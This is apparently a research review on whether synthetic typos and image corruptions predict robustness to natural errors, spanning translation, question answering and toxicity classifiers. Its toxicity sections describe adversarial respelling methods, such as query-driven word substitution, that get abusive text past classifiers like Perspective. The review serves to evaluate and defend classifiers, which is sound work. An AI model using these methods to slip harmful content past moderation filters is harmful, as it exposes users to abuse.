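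The average over corruptions also hides correlations with opposite signs. Models that did better than expected on simulated fog tended to do worse than expected on sets of similar video frames, with correlations of about −0.6. Altered brightness was the best single predictor for ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56 in one version of the test. But training on a corruption that predicts fairly well does not necessarily help. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness was still slightly below the line on ImageNetV2, at −0.3, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

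### Can a better choice of corruptions predict more?

Taori and colleagues left open the possibility that some synthetic tests would predict better than others. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for a way to choose those tests. They argue that a benchmark with five kinds of noise and one colour change mostly measures resistance to noise, while natural shifts change many features at once.

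They began with 40 corruptions. To measure how much each pair overlaps, they trained one model on each corruption and tested it on the other. Suppose an ordinary model keeps 50% of its accuracy on blurred images. Training on blur raises this to 80%, and training on noise raises it to 65%, half the gain. If training on blur gives a quarter of the gain on noisy images that training on noise does, the overlap score is the average of a half and a quarter, 0.375.

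A clustering algorithm then grouped corruptions with similar overlap scores into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. The categories also held for 21 other models. Losses from two corruptions in the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions in different categories.

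Laugros and colleagues next built thousands of random benchmarks and correlated models' losses on each with their losses on five natural test sets. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. With eighteen corruptions, three from each category, it reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. When twelve-corruption benchmarks were less evenly split among the categories, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

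These correlations look much stronger than those Taori and colleagues found, but they are based on raw losses, not effective robustness, so differences in the models' general ability could explain part of them. Laugros and colleagues write that their models had comparable clean accuracies, but the models ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs. Taori and colleagues measured clean accuracies of about 70% and 84% for models of these types.

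Clean accuracy might also explain an exception that puzzled Laugros and colleagues. The standard benchmark predicted losses on ImageNetV2 better than the balanced ones did (0.857 compared with 0.785). Clean accuracy explains nearly all the differences between ordinary models on ImageNetV2, so a benchmark can predict losses there by tracking clean accuracy alone. The advantage of balanced benchmarks is plausible, especially since it was larger on drawings and other artistic images, but nobody has shown in these experiments that it remains after correcting for clean accuracy.

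### Later revisions

More recent work supports matching a synthetic test to a particular natural condition, although it isn't enough for the two to look similar. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models' average scores on fifteen corruptions correlated at 0.759 with their scores in real bad weather and darkness, and the researchers concluded that corruptions are a reliable proxy. They too used raw scores, from models designed between 2015 and 2023, so the correlation may only reflect newer models being better at everything.

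Synthetic snow predicted scores in real snow well (0.867), even though people thought it looked unlike real snow. Synthetic fog predicted scores in real fog poorly (0.349), and synthetic frost predicted them better (0.680). This is a reason to be cautious about Zhao and colleagues' ratings of how natural their typos looked, because a perturbation that looks natural may still predict badly.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's effective robustness depends on which clean test is used. Models trained on LAION, a large set of captioned web images, averaged 5.96 points above the line when ImageNet was the clean test. When the researchers added a second clean test drawn from LAION and fitted a plane instead of a line, the average was zero. A model trained on data unlike the clean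 test gets a low clean score, so the line predicts too low a score for it on the shifted test, and the model looks robust. This weakens the main positive result in Taori and colleagues' study, that larger and more varied training data sometimes improves robustness, although the two studies mostly examined different models.

Corruptions have also become less useful as training sets have grown. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web images already contain blur and compression artefacts, so a high score may mean only that a model saw the same distortions in training. Scores on older benchmarks are levelling off near the top, and the paper proposes six new distortions to replace those benchmarks. *CNS-Bench* (2025) adds that models can change rank as a corruption gets stronger, for example as contrast falls through seven levels, which an average over all the levels hides.

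Other studies question whether the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift is reliable. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse this relationship, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse under the shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many benchmarks show a line only because they leave out the shifts that would hurt models relying on misleading cues.

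The line can also hold on average but fail for a large part of the data, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets consisted of online comments labelled toxic or not. They trained 710 language models and used an algorithm to search the 52,823 test comments for a subset on which models with better overall scores did worse. It found a subset of about 25,000 comments, nearly half the total. The result is less surprising because the algorithm was designed to find this pattern, but the researchers also checked it on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the usual positive correlation. A toxicity classifier with a better overall score could therefore be worse on a large share of the comments it classifies.

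### What carries over to text

The correction for general ability applies directly to text. If a new guard model beats an old one on misspelt prompts, the developer should ask how much of that gain to expect from its better score on clean prompts. Laugros and colleagues' advice about balance also makes sense for text. Swapped, dropped and doubled letters probably overlap a lot, so a benchmark that averages over all three and adds one slang test mostly measures resistance to typing slips. Someone would have to test whether balanced text benchmarks predict better.

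Other parts are harder to transfer. A line fitted to only four guard models is nearly useless, and Shi and colleagues' correction requires knowing what each model trained on, which many developers keep private. The comparison with images may also be too pessimistic in one respect. Most of the natural image tests changed the scene or the source of the photographs, so they are more like leave-one-dataset-out tests of prompt classifiers than comparisons of synthetic and real typos. Comparing synthetic and real snow is a closer parallel to the typo comparison.

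Letters are also discrete, so a program can't change one by degrees, as it can blur a photograph. The number of edits is a poor substitute for the strength of a blur, because one edit may leave a word easy to recognise while another turns it into a different word. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but changing one letter turns "How do I make a bomb?" into "How do I make a comb?", which a model should answer.

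The biggest difference from image recognition is that missed harm and false alarms have different consequences, whereas ImageNet accuracy counts every wrong answer equally. Suppose two guard models have the same accuracy on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Typos make the first miss another 4% of the harmful prompts and the second flag another 4% of the harmless ones. Both lose 2 points of accuracy, so their effective robustness is identical, even though the first now lets more harm through and the second blocks more legitimate users.

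A developer can avoid this by setting the threshold on clean text and fitting separate lines for detection and false alarms. Even then, the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so if a model catches every harmful prompt in the clean test, she can't plot it on the detection line until she uses a harder or larger test.

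## Do language models that withstand synthetic typos also handle real ones?

They do to some extent. In translation and question answering, researchers have tested the same systems on both synthetic typos and errors people made, which safety researchers rarely do. The most and least robust systems are usually the same on both kinds of text, but the ranking of the systems in between often changes. The drop in a system's performance on synthetic typos also poorly predicts the size of its drop on real ones.

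### An early disagreement about training

Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, corrupted French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and ran them through systems that translate into English. Their synthetic errors were swapped letters, scrambled words and letters replaced by neighbouring keys. They also collected human misspellings from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, and replaced every word for which they had one. These human-sourced perturbations were heavy, altering 40% to 51% of the words.

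Both kinds of error greatly lowered translation quality. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the short word sequences it shares with a human one. On German, the charCNN system scored 34.8 with clean text, 9.3 with a letter swap in every word of four or more letters, and 14.0 with the human errors.

Three systems translated both German and Czech. In German, they ranked in the same order with swapped letters as with human errors. In Czech, the order reversed completely, and charCNN scored highest with swaps and lowest with human errors. But much of that reversal comes from differences on clean text, where Nematus was almost 4 points ahead. If the Czech systems are ranked by how many points they lost relative to clean text, the two orders differ only in which system is first and which is second.

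Belinkov and Bisk then found that training on synthetic errors barely helped with human ones. Training charCNN on a mixture of scrambled words and keyboard errors raised its German score on human errors from 14.0 to 15.6, but lowered its Czech score from 10.2 to 8.7. Training on the human errors themselves raised the German score to 34.6, although that comparison favors training on human errors because the misspellings in the training and test text came from the same list.

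The next year, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They used the same talks and sources of human errors, but also trained on words with deleted or inserted letters and left 60% of the training words clean. When the test text contained as many human errors as possible, this training recovered half of the BLEU points lost to those errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech.

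The choice of edits seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained on one kind of edit at a time, deletions added 4.9 points in German and insertions added 2.5, while random letter replacements slightly lowered the score. This fits what Belinkov and Bisk found in about 40 of the German human errors. About a third were omitted letters, as in "Babysiter", and another third were phonetic spellings, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", neither of which their own generators produced.

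The benefit was much smaller at realistic error rates. With human errors in 2.4% of German words, training on synthetic errors raised the score by 0.2 points, but it lowered the score on clean text by 0.7. On Reddit posts from MTNT, it lowered the score by 0.5 in one translation direction and raised it by 0.5 in the other. So training on synthetic errors can help a model handle real misspellings if the errors include the right edits, but there is little evidence that it helps with social media text.

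### Four translation systems on typos and tweets

Peters and Martins come closer to addressing whether a test built from synthetic typos predicts anything, which is a slightly different question from whether a model can learn from those typos. They compared four systems: OPUS, a set of small models that each translate between two languages; NLLB, a larger model covering 202 languages; Tower, a language model tuned for translation; and GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT.

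Their synthetic measure is a slope. They corrupted a growing share of the words in a clean benchmark and scored the translations with COMET, a model that rates a translation by comparing it with the original and a human version. They then fitted a straight line through zero:

change in COMET = slope × share of words corrupted

A slope of −65.8 means that a system would lose 65.8 points if every word contained an error.

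For real text, they used the social media posts in MultiLexNorm, which come with corrected versions but no human translations. Each system translated a post twice, once as written and once corrected. A second rating model, which needs no human translation, scored both results against the corrected post:

loss = QE(corrected post, translation of corrected post) − QE(corrected post, translation of original post)

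QE is that model's rating. The loss is close to zero if the slang and misspellings didn't affect translation quality. These results are for German-to-English translation.

| System | Clean benchmark | Slope, letter swaps | Slope, keyboard errors | Loss on real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.24 | −65.8 | −64.5 | 4.04 |
| NLLB | 89.31 | −18.2 | −20.2 | 2.70 |
| Tower | 89.62 | −28.5 | −29.5 | 2.18 |
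| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | −4.4 | −9.2 | 1.32 |

GPT-3.5 is the most robust system and OPUS the least robust on both synthetic typos and real posts. NLLB and Tower swap ranks, so Spearman's ρ is 0.8, which is weak evidence with only four systems. The gaps are also smaller on real posts, where OPUS loses three times as much as GPT-3.5, compared with fifteen times as much under letter swaps.

From English to German, NLLB and Tower, the two middle systems, keep their order when letters are swapped, dropped or doubled, and switch places only under keyboard errors. A developer using synthetic typos to choose between them would therefore reach a different answer depending on the language and the type of typo. On real posts, Tower lost less quality than NLLB in all four translation directions tested.

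The clean benchmark scores were better predictors. In both directions between English and German, they rank the systems in exactly the same order as the losses on real posts do. This could be luck, since there are only four systems and Tower and GPT-3.5 are almost tied on clean German. But the same problem led image-recognition researchers to measure effective robustness.

The slopes can also roughly predict the size of the loss. Annotators changed 6.9% of the words in the English posts, so a system with a slope of −73.6 should lose about 0.069 × 73.6 = 5.1 points on them. Here are the predictions for English to German beside the actual losses.

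| System | Predicted from swaps | Predicted from keyboard errors | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 5.08 | 5.12 | 6.54 |
| NLLB | 1.55 | 1.81 | 2.73 |
| Tower | 1.34 | 1.98 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 1.15 |

Letter swaps underestimate OPUS's loss by about a fifth and GPT-3.5's by about three quarters, though the comparison is loose because the two rating models have different scales and the benchmark sentences are not tweets. A plausible reason for the gap is that GPT-3.5 made almost no mistakes on typing slips, so most of its loss came from slang and abbreviations, which the generators don't produce. If so, synthetic typos will underestimate the losses of the most robust systems by the largest factor.

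Some of the measured loss may not be a failure. If a system turns a slangy tweet into slangy German, the rating model compares that translation with a tidy English sentence and may give it a lower score. Peters and Martins also measured how similar the translations of the original and corrected posts were, once by shared words and once by meaning. From German to English, GPT-3.5 comes first on all three measures, but the order of the other systems is different on each, with Tower last by shared words.

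A better test would use posts that have both a corrected version and a human translation, but Peters and Martins knew of no such collection. Bawden and Sagot (2023) built one, *RoCS-MT*, from English Reddit comments, which they corrected by hand and had professionals translate into five languages. They chose the comments for their non-standard language, so an average loss on them would overstate the loss on ordinary Reddit text, but the collection would still be useful for checking rankings.

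### How much does tokenisation explain?

Typos split words into more tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads. Peters and Martins compared this effect across systems by putting a keyboard error in every English word and counting the tokens per word.

| System | Clean | With keyboard errors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 117% |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 57% |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 74% |
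| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 80% |

OPUS has the largest increase in token count and the steepest decline in translation quality, so its tokeniser may be part of the cause. But NLLB's token count rises less than GPT-3.5's, and NLLB still loses about three times as much quality as GPT-3.5 from keyboard errors when translating English into German.

Korean is harder to explain by tokenisation, because a model can keep many tokens intact and still fail to recover the meaning. GPT-3.5 and Tower split Korean words into many small tokens, so an error in one place leaves most of the others unchanged. When every word had letters swapped, the overlap between the noisy and clean token sequences was 39.5 out of 100 for GPT-3.5 and 50.0 for Tower, compared with 21.6 for OPUS. Yet GPT-3.5 lost 20.9 points on the slope measure with swaps in Korean, almost five times as much as with swaps in German.

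The number of parameters or languages doesn't fully explain how well a model handles typos either. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much translation quality as OPUS when translating English with swapped letters into French. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters did far better. Training data may explain the remaining difference, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

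Tokenisation may also partly explain why typo tests exaggerate the gap between systems. A system with a fragile tokeniser will do very badly on a test that corrupts every word, but less badly on posts where many of the odd spellings are common abbreviations.

### Why spelling correction helped on typos but not on Reddit

A developer could use a typo test to decide whether to put a spelling corrector in front of a model. Peters and Martins tried two correctors: JamSpell, a fast spell checker that takes neighbouring words into account, and mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained to repair misspelt text.

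Correcting synthetic English typos with mT5 helped the weakest system, OPUS, the most. When at least half the words contained errors, correction raised OPUS's score for translation into French by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without. On clean text, mT5 never lowered any system's score by more than 0.11 points, so using it seemed to carry little risk.

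On Reddit posts, both correctors made every system worse by at least a point. OPUS fell from 77.5 to 76.4 with either one. A developer who knew that spelling errors are rare on Reddit would still not have expected this, because results on the clean benchmark suggested that correction would do almost no harm. The losses probably occurred because Reddit posts contain few real misspellings to repair but many names, slang words and unusual phrases that a corrector can damage. Both correctors were also trained on other kinds of text.

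The average again combines gains and losses. With Tower as the translator, correction with mT5 improved 29.2% of the Reddit translations and worsened 34.5%. Picking the best of the three versions of each translation (uncorrected, JamSpell and mT5) would have raised OPUS's score to 78.7, so correction could help if it were used only where it improves the translation. Training on Reddit text helped more, raising OPUS to 79.4. That is slightly above NLLB without such training, even though NLLB is far more robust to synthetic typos. Much of OPUS's difficulty with Reddit therefore came from not having been trained on the way people write there.

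Spelling correction does work on text whose main problem is misspelling. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with human errors through Google's spell checker, accepted the first suggestion each time, and then translated the result with Google Translate. BLEU rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German. It fell from 12.3 to 11.2 for Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms.

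### Questions that people typed and spoke

*NoiseQA* offers a cleaner comparison, because its synthetic and human errors affect the same questions. Three people retyped 1,190 questions without seeing their own typing, so they couldn't correct their slips. The synthetic version replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in about a quarter of the words. A synthetic voice and human speakers also read the questions aloud, and the same Google speech recogniser transcribed both.

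Four models then used a given passage to answer the questions. The losses below are in points of F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | Clean F1 | Synthetic typos | Human retyping | Synthetic voice | Human voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
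| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 10.8 |

The results for typing are nearly the same as those for translation. RoBERTa is the most robust model and BiDAF the least on both synthetic and human typos, while the middle two change places. Their losses differ by less than a point each time, so the change could be chance. Here the synthetic test did add information to the clean scores. BERT is marginally ahead of RoBERTa on clean text, but RoBERTa leads by 3.3 points on synthetic typos and 1.5 on human ones. The researchers conclude that synthetic errors could help choose a model when real ones are unavailable, and their results support this when the differences between models are clear.

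Synthetic typos lowered scores by 11.1 points on average, compared with 2.4 for human ones. Most of the gap comes from the number of errors, since the retyped questions had errors in only about 9% of words. But each percentage point of corrupted words lowered scores by about 0.44 points in the synthetic version and 0.27 in the human one, so matching the error rate would not have closed the gap entirely. Which words contained the errors could explain some of the rest. BERT's score fell 11.7 points when all the nouns and adjectives were altered, but 6.7 when all the pronouns, articles and conjunctions were.

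With speech, by contrast, the synthetic test underestimated the loss by more than half. The models lost 5.3 points on average with the synthetic voice and 13.9 with human speakers. The test still ranked all four models correctly. The synthetic voice was too clear, but the same recogniser misheard both it and the human speakers, which may be why the errors affected the models in similar proportions. Typo generators and people typing share no such step.

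The retyped questions also leave out many of the errors real users make. The typists copied correctly spelled text, so they had no chance to misspell an unfamiliar name and no reason to write "u" for "you". DL-Typo is a set of search queries that real users misspelled, and *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) tests systems on it as well as on synthetic typos. But DL-Typo has only 60 queries, too few to reliably rank systems of similar robustness.

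### Recent studies mostly measure loss

Several newer studies use more realistic errors or larger models but don't test whether scores on synthetic errors predict scores on natural ones. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected WikiTypo, a list of misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. They inserted these misspellings into test sentences and measured how much performance dropped for nine models with up to 13 billion parameters. Average drops ranged from 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points, with errors in roughly 8% to 15% of words.

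WikiTypo's misspellings come from people, but the selection is narrow because it keeps only those one edit away from the correct word. It contains few misspelt names, so one of the three tasks, finding names in a sentence, uses synthetic keyboard errors. BLOOM and Falcon have the largest average losses, mainly because they did badly at finding names. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, with typos from Wikipedia, they lost 5.4 and 5.7 points, less than the much smaller mBERT and XLM-R, which lost 6.5 and 6.1. The models rank differently on synthetic and human errors, but the tasks also differ, so the experiment can't show whether the errors or the task caused the change.

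Model size didn't consistently predict robustness either. Among five versions of mT5, the largest model's scores dropped least on average, but the smallest model's had the second-smallest drop. The smallest model also scored low on text without typos, at least on the sentence task (69%, compared with 87% for the largest), so it had fewer right answers to lose.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested real edits beyond typos. They took reading tests based on Wikipedia and replaced each passage with a later revision, keeping only questions whose answers still appeared in the new text. The changes are all natural, and many are improvements, such as copy-editing or added detail. Sixteen BERT-family models lost at most 1.5% of their overall score on two standard tests.

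That small average again combined opposite effects. DistilBERT's score fell by 2.8% on questions with an answer in the passage and rose by 1.7% on questions without one. Most of the other models also lost more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, or improved on the latter. This would happen if the edits made the models more likely to call a question unanswerable.

Wu and colleagues also found that the location of an edit mattered more than its type, which made no clear difference. Copy-editing was about as common in passages that caused a model to fail as in those that didn't. For answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every model still answered correctly, but in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one model failed. A generator that imitates the mix of edits people make but places them at random could therefore fail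 to reproduce the feature that best separates harmless edits from damaging ones.

Newer language models also failed on some of these revised passages, but two of the test sets contain only cases that a BERT-type model had already got wrong. Results on those two sets show that different models share some weaknesses, but can't be used to estimate the average loss in performance. In line with Karpukhin and colleagues' results, the study also found that training on synthetic perturbations made BERT-type models more robust to real revisions, sometimes more so than training on other real revisions.

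In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2026), Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues altered the instruction to translate but not the text to be translated. They gave six models instructions with random letter changes, with misspellings modelled on those of native speakers and learners, or with simplified or casual wording. The correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original was 0.77 for random changes, 0.49 for the modelled misspellings and 0.18 for simplified phrases.

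Schmidtová and colleagues take this as a sign that models cope better with realistic errors because they have seen them in training. That may be true, but a correlation measures how closely quality follows the amount of change, not how steeply quality falls. The random changes also covered a wider range, up to instructions that no person could read, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. For one of the four instructions, the correlation was instead higher for modelled misspellings (0.67) than for random changes (0.61). Most importantly, both kinds of error are simulated. The experiment shows that the choice of generator matters, but not which generator, if either, predicts the effect of real users' errors.

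Its closer look at the outputs showed that misspelt instructions often left the translation itself almost unchanged, but made the models add comments, repeat the source text or answer in the wrong language. The automatic scores counted the extra text as poor translation. For most of the models, the main problem was that they followed the instruction less exactly, although the scores alone would suggest that typos had damaged their ability to translate.

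## Do toxicity classifiers fail on real respellings as they fail on synthetic ones?

Toxicity classifiers fail on both real and synthetic respellings, and one synthetic method approximately predicts the average size of the failure on real ones. But synthetic tests can misidentify which classifier is more robust. Most of the evidence comes from human-sourced perturbations, in which a program inserts real respellings into other sentences.

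Toxicity detection is a harder case than translation because some users want the system to fail and choose which word to disguise. A realistic test therefore has to reproduce both the spellings these users choose and where they appear in the sentence.

### How many synthetic respellings do people use?

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares three synthetic methods with respellings from real text. TextBugger makes small letter edits that resemble typos, VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug swaps in characters that look similar. The paper's own method, ANTHRO, searches 18.3 million texts, mostly from collections of abusive comments. It gives every word a code for its sound, and treats two words as versions of each other if they share a code and differ by only a few letters. "Democrats" and "demokRATs", for example, have the same code. The main experiments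 allowed only one edit, not counting changes in capitalization, which excluded "dirrrty" (two added letters) and most abbreviations.

To measure realism, the researchers had each method respell a list of offensive words and counted how many of the respellings appeared in real comments.

| Method | Found in Reddit comments | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
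| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The Reddit figures cover only five very common offensive words and count respellings that at least 50 people had used. The news figures cover more than 3,000 words and count any respelling that appeared at least once in 34 million comments. TextBugger's 51.6% is 126 respellings out of 244, and VIPER's 3.2% is one out of 31.

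ANTHRO's shares are high partly because the texts it searches include Reddit and news comments. More surprisingly, 44% of its respellings never appeared in the 34 million news comments. People may use a respelling on one site but not on another, so even a list of real respellings may not suit the site where a classifier will be used.

These are also shares of distinct respellings, so they don't show how often people use each one. The 7.1% of TextBugger's output that appears in news comments could include some of the most common respellings. But some of the matches may be accidental. For example, TextBugger can turn "dumb" into "dub", which people write, but not as an insult.

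Changing "dumb" to "dub" can change a sentence's meaning, so a classifier that stops flagging the sentence may be correct. Counting that as a failure would exaggerate the classifier's weakness. Le and colleagues checked for such changes in meaning by showing people pairs of altered sentences, one from each method, where BERT had misclassified both. People more often chose ANTHRO's version as closer to the original meaning and as more likely to have been written by a human.

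### The tests disagree about which classifier is more robust

Le and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They then ran a program that repeatedly queries each classifier. It estimates which words matter most to the decision, then tries the available respellings of those words until the decision changes. The program's success rate is the share of correctly flagged texts that it gets past the classifier. The success rates below are for each source of respellings, averaged over the three tasks.

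| Respellings | Success against BERT | Success against RoBERTa | More robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 82.7% | 78.7% | RoBERTa |
| DeepWordBug | 58.0% | 44.0% | RoBERTa |
| VIPER | 7.3% | 99.7% | BERT |
| ANTHRO | 75.0% | 85.0% | BERT |

TextBugger is the most realistic of the synthetic methods, yet it ranks the two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, in the opposite order from ANTHRO. VIPER gives the same ranking as ANTHRO, although people almost never write text like VIPER's. With only two classifiers, a useless test would match ANTHRO's ranking half the time, and VIPER's match does seem to be a coincidence, because this version of BERT strips accents from text before processing it but RoBERTa doesn't. When the researchers stripped accents for RoBERTa too, VIPER's success rate against it fell to about 10%.

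Capital letters probably explain much of the ANTHRO result. This version of BERT converts all text to lower case, so "democrats" and "democRATs" become the same input, while RoBERTa keeps them distinct. ANTHRO is the only one of the four methods that uses capitals. The experiment therefore can't show which model copes better with changes to the letters themselves. The difference still matters to a website choosing between these two classifiers, because people do write this way and the conversion to lower case is part of the system. A synthetic test that also varied capitals might have produced the same result as ANTHRO.

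TextBugger did better at predicting the size of the failure. It overestimated ANTHRO's success rate against BERT by about 8 points and underestimated it against RoBERTa by about 6, so the averages over both classifiers were close, at 80.7% for TextBugger and 80.0% for ANTHRO. But a developer who used TextBugger to choose between the classifiers would have picked RoBERTa, which ANTHRO fooled more often.

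Synthetic respellings also exaggerated the benefit of a spelling corrector, as they did in translation. Le and colleagues first removed accents and lookalike characters, which made VIPER and DeepWordBug nearly harmless. They then added NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector, which lowered TextBugger's average success rate by 14.7 points but ANTHRO's by only 7.5. They attribute the gap to how correctors are trained. Correctors learn from fixed lists of common misspellings or from random letter changes, which they say resemble TextBugger's edits more than they resemble the varied respellings in real posts.

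The disagreement is even larger for SoundCNN, an experimental classifier the researchers built to process the sound codes of words instead of their spellings. ANTHRO's human-sourced respellings got past it only 10% of the time, compared with 75% for BERT. When the program could also use TextBugger's synthetic edits, it succeeded 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying, slightly more often than against BERT.

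In this case the human-sourced test is probably the misleading one, because its respellings come from real posts but were collected in a way that favours SoundCNN. ANTHRO finds respellings by matching sound codes, and SoundCNN processes almost nothing except sound codes, so most of the altered sentences must have given it nearly the same input as the originals. Abbreviations that drop several consonants would change the code, but ANTHRO's one-edit limit excludes them.

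Synthetic tests can also rank classifiers clearly for reasons that have little to do with spelling. *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal et al., 2024) tested two toxicity classifiers on sentences stating that people of a given nationality deserve to die. A large RoBERTa model flagged 100% of the correctly spelled sentences and 92.75% of those with a typo in the verb. DistilBERT, a much smaller model, flagged 12.75% and 0.7%. RoBERTa lost 7 points and DistilBERT lost 12, but DistilBERT could lose at most 12.75 because it missed most of the sentences even when they were spelled correctly. The typos were also in the verb, while someone trying to avoid a filter might well disguise a different word.

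### The same kind of respelling does more damage in some words

Few people who post abuse can query a classifier hundreds of times first, so success rates like those above are closer to a worst case than to a typical case. Le and colleagues came closer to a typical case when they tested Perspective API, a Google Jigsaw service that scores comments for toxicity. They replaced randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments with ANTHRO's respellings. On the researchers' measure, Perspective scored 0.95 for the original comments, 0.90 with a quarter of the text respelt, and 0.82 with half respelt. When a program could choose the words and also use TextBugger's edits, the score fell to 0.12.

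The figures must be the share of the 200 comments that Perspective flagged. The researchers call this measure precision, which normally means the share of flagged comments that are toxic. But all 200 comments were toxic, so precision in that sense would always be 1.

A person disguising a word knows less than the program but chooses which word to alter better than chance. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems against Targeted Intentional Noise*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) tried to find out how much better. They gave three people 100 hateful posts and asked them to mark the three words in each that they would be most likely to alter to get the post past a filter. The annotators agreed fairly well on the words and their order of priority. The researchers combined these choices into a dictionary, then used a script to alter at most one dictionary word in each post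 of four test sets. They repeated this with twelve kinds of alteration and twelve types of detection system.

Altering a random word had little effect. Altering a word chosen by people did almost as much damage as altering one chosen by inspecting the internals of a trained classifier, even though the two methods agreed only moderately on which words matter most (Spearman's ρ = 0.42). Altering every word did the most damage, but Aggarwal and Zesch set that result aside as unrealistic because people would also find the posts hard to read.

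A test with one random typo per post will therefore underestimate the effect of deliberate respelling, and a test that corrupts every word will overestimate it. Wu and colleagues found something similar with revised Wikipedia passages, where the location of an edit mattered more than its type. In Aggarwal and Zesch's toxicity study, three graduates imagining a task may not have chosen the same positions for alterations as real posters would. Those positions were still fairly realistic, but the spellings were machine-made, whereas Le and colleagues put real spellings in positions chosen by a machine.

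### Perspective on 1,339 checked sentences

*NoisyHate* (2023) turned five types of human-sourced respellings into a fixed benchmark. Human checks reduced the initial 2,120 sentences to 1,707 and then to 1,339. These checks matter because a faulty alteration can look like a classifier's mistake, as it did in most of the apparent failures that Moshood and colleagues reviewed.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's accuracy fell from 0.814 with standard spelling to 0.672 with the respellings. A BERT classifier scored 0.557.

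Since the benchmark has no harmless texts, accuracy is the share of toxic sentences that the classifier detects. Perspective missed about 249 of the 1,339 sentences in standard spelling and about 439 when respelt, an increase of 76%. Accuracy fell by 14.2 points, which is too much to be explained by chance. Even if 600 individual decisions had changed, the standard error would be √600/1,339, or 1.8 points.

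Perspective's loss on *NoisyHate* is close to the 13 points it lost in Le and colleagues' test when half of each comment was respelt at random. *NoisyHate* mainly respells the key word of a sentence, so it probably changes much less text for a similar loss. That would fit the finding that position matters, but the two tests used different sentences, and Jigsaw may have updated Perspective between them.

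The spellings in *NoisyHate* are real, but an algorithm inserted them into the sentences. Someone who disguises an insult may also use slang or abbreviations in the rest of the message, which could make the hostility harder or easier for a classifier to detect. A model also helped choose which word to replace, which could make the test harder than real use. Aggarwal and Zesch's results suggest that this difference may be modest, because altering words chosen by people lowered classifier performance nearly as much as altering words chosen by a model.

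The lack of harmless texts is a more serious limitation. A classifier that flagged every message with an unusual spelling would score 100% on the respelt sentences, but would be useless on a website where people write "u" and "gonna". Toxicity labels can be biased against some dialects, so false alarms on informal text could fall mostly on particular groups, which this benchmark can't measure.

Without harmless texts, we also cannot tell whether Perspective got worse at separating toxic comments from harmless ones or whether respelling lowered all scores alike. If it lowered all scores alike, a lower threshold would recover the lost detections, but it would also cause more false alarms on comments with standard spelling, because a website has to apply the same threshold to them.

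### Old examples overstate robustness

*NoisyHate* also includes a table of synthetic examples from earlier publications. Perspective had previously missed these examples, but by the time of the study it recognised most of them as toxic. It still lost 14 points on the benchmark's human-sourced respellings, so a developer who relied on the published examples would have thought it much more robust than it was.

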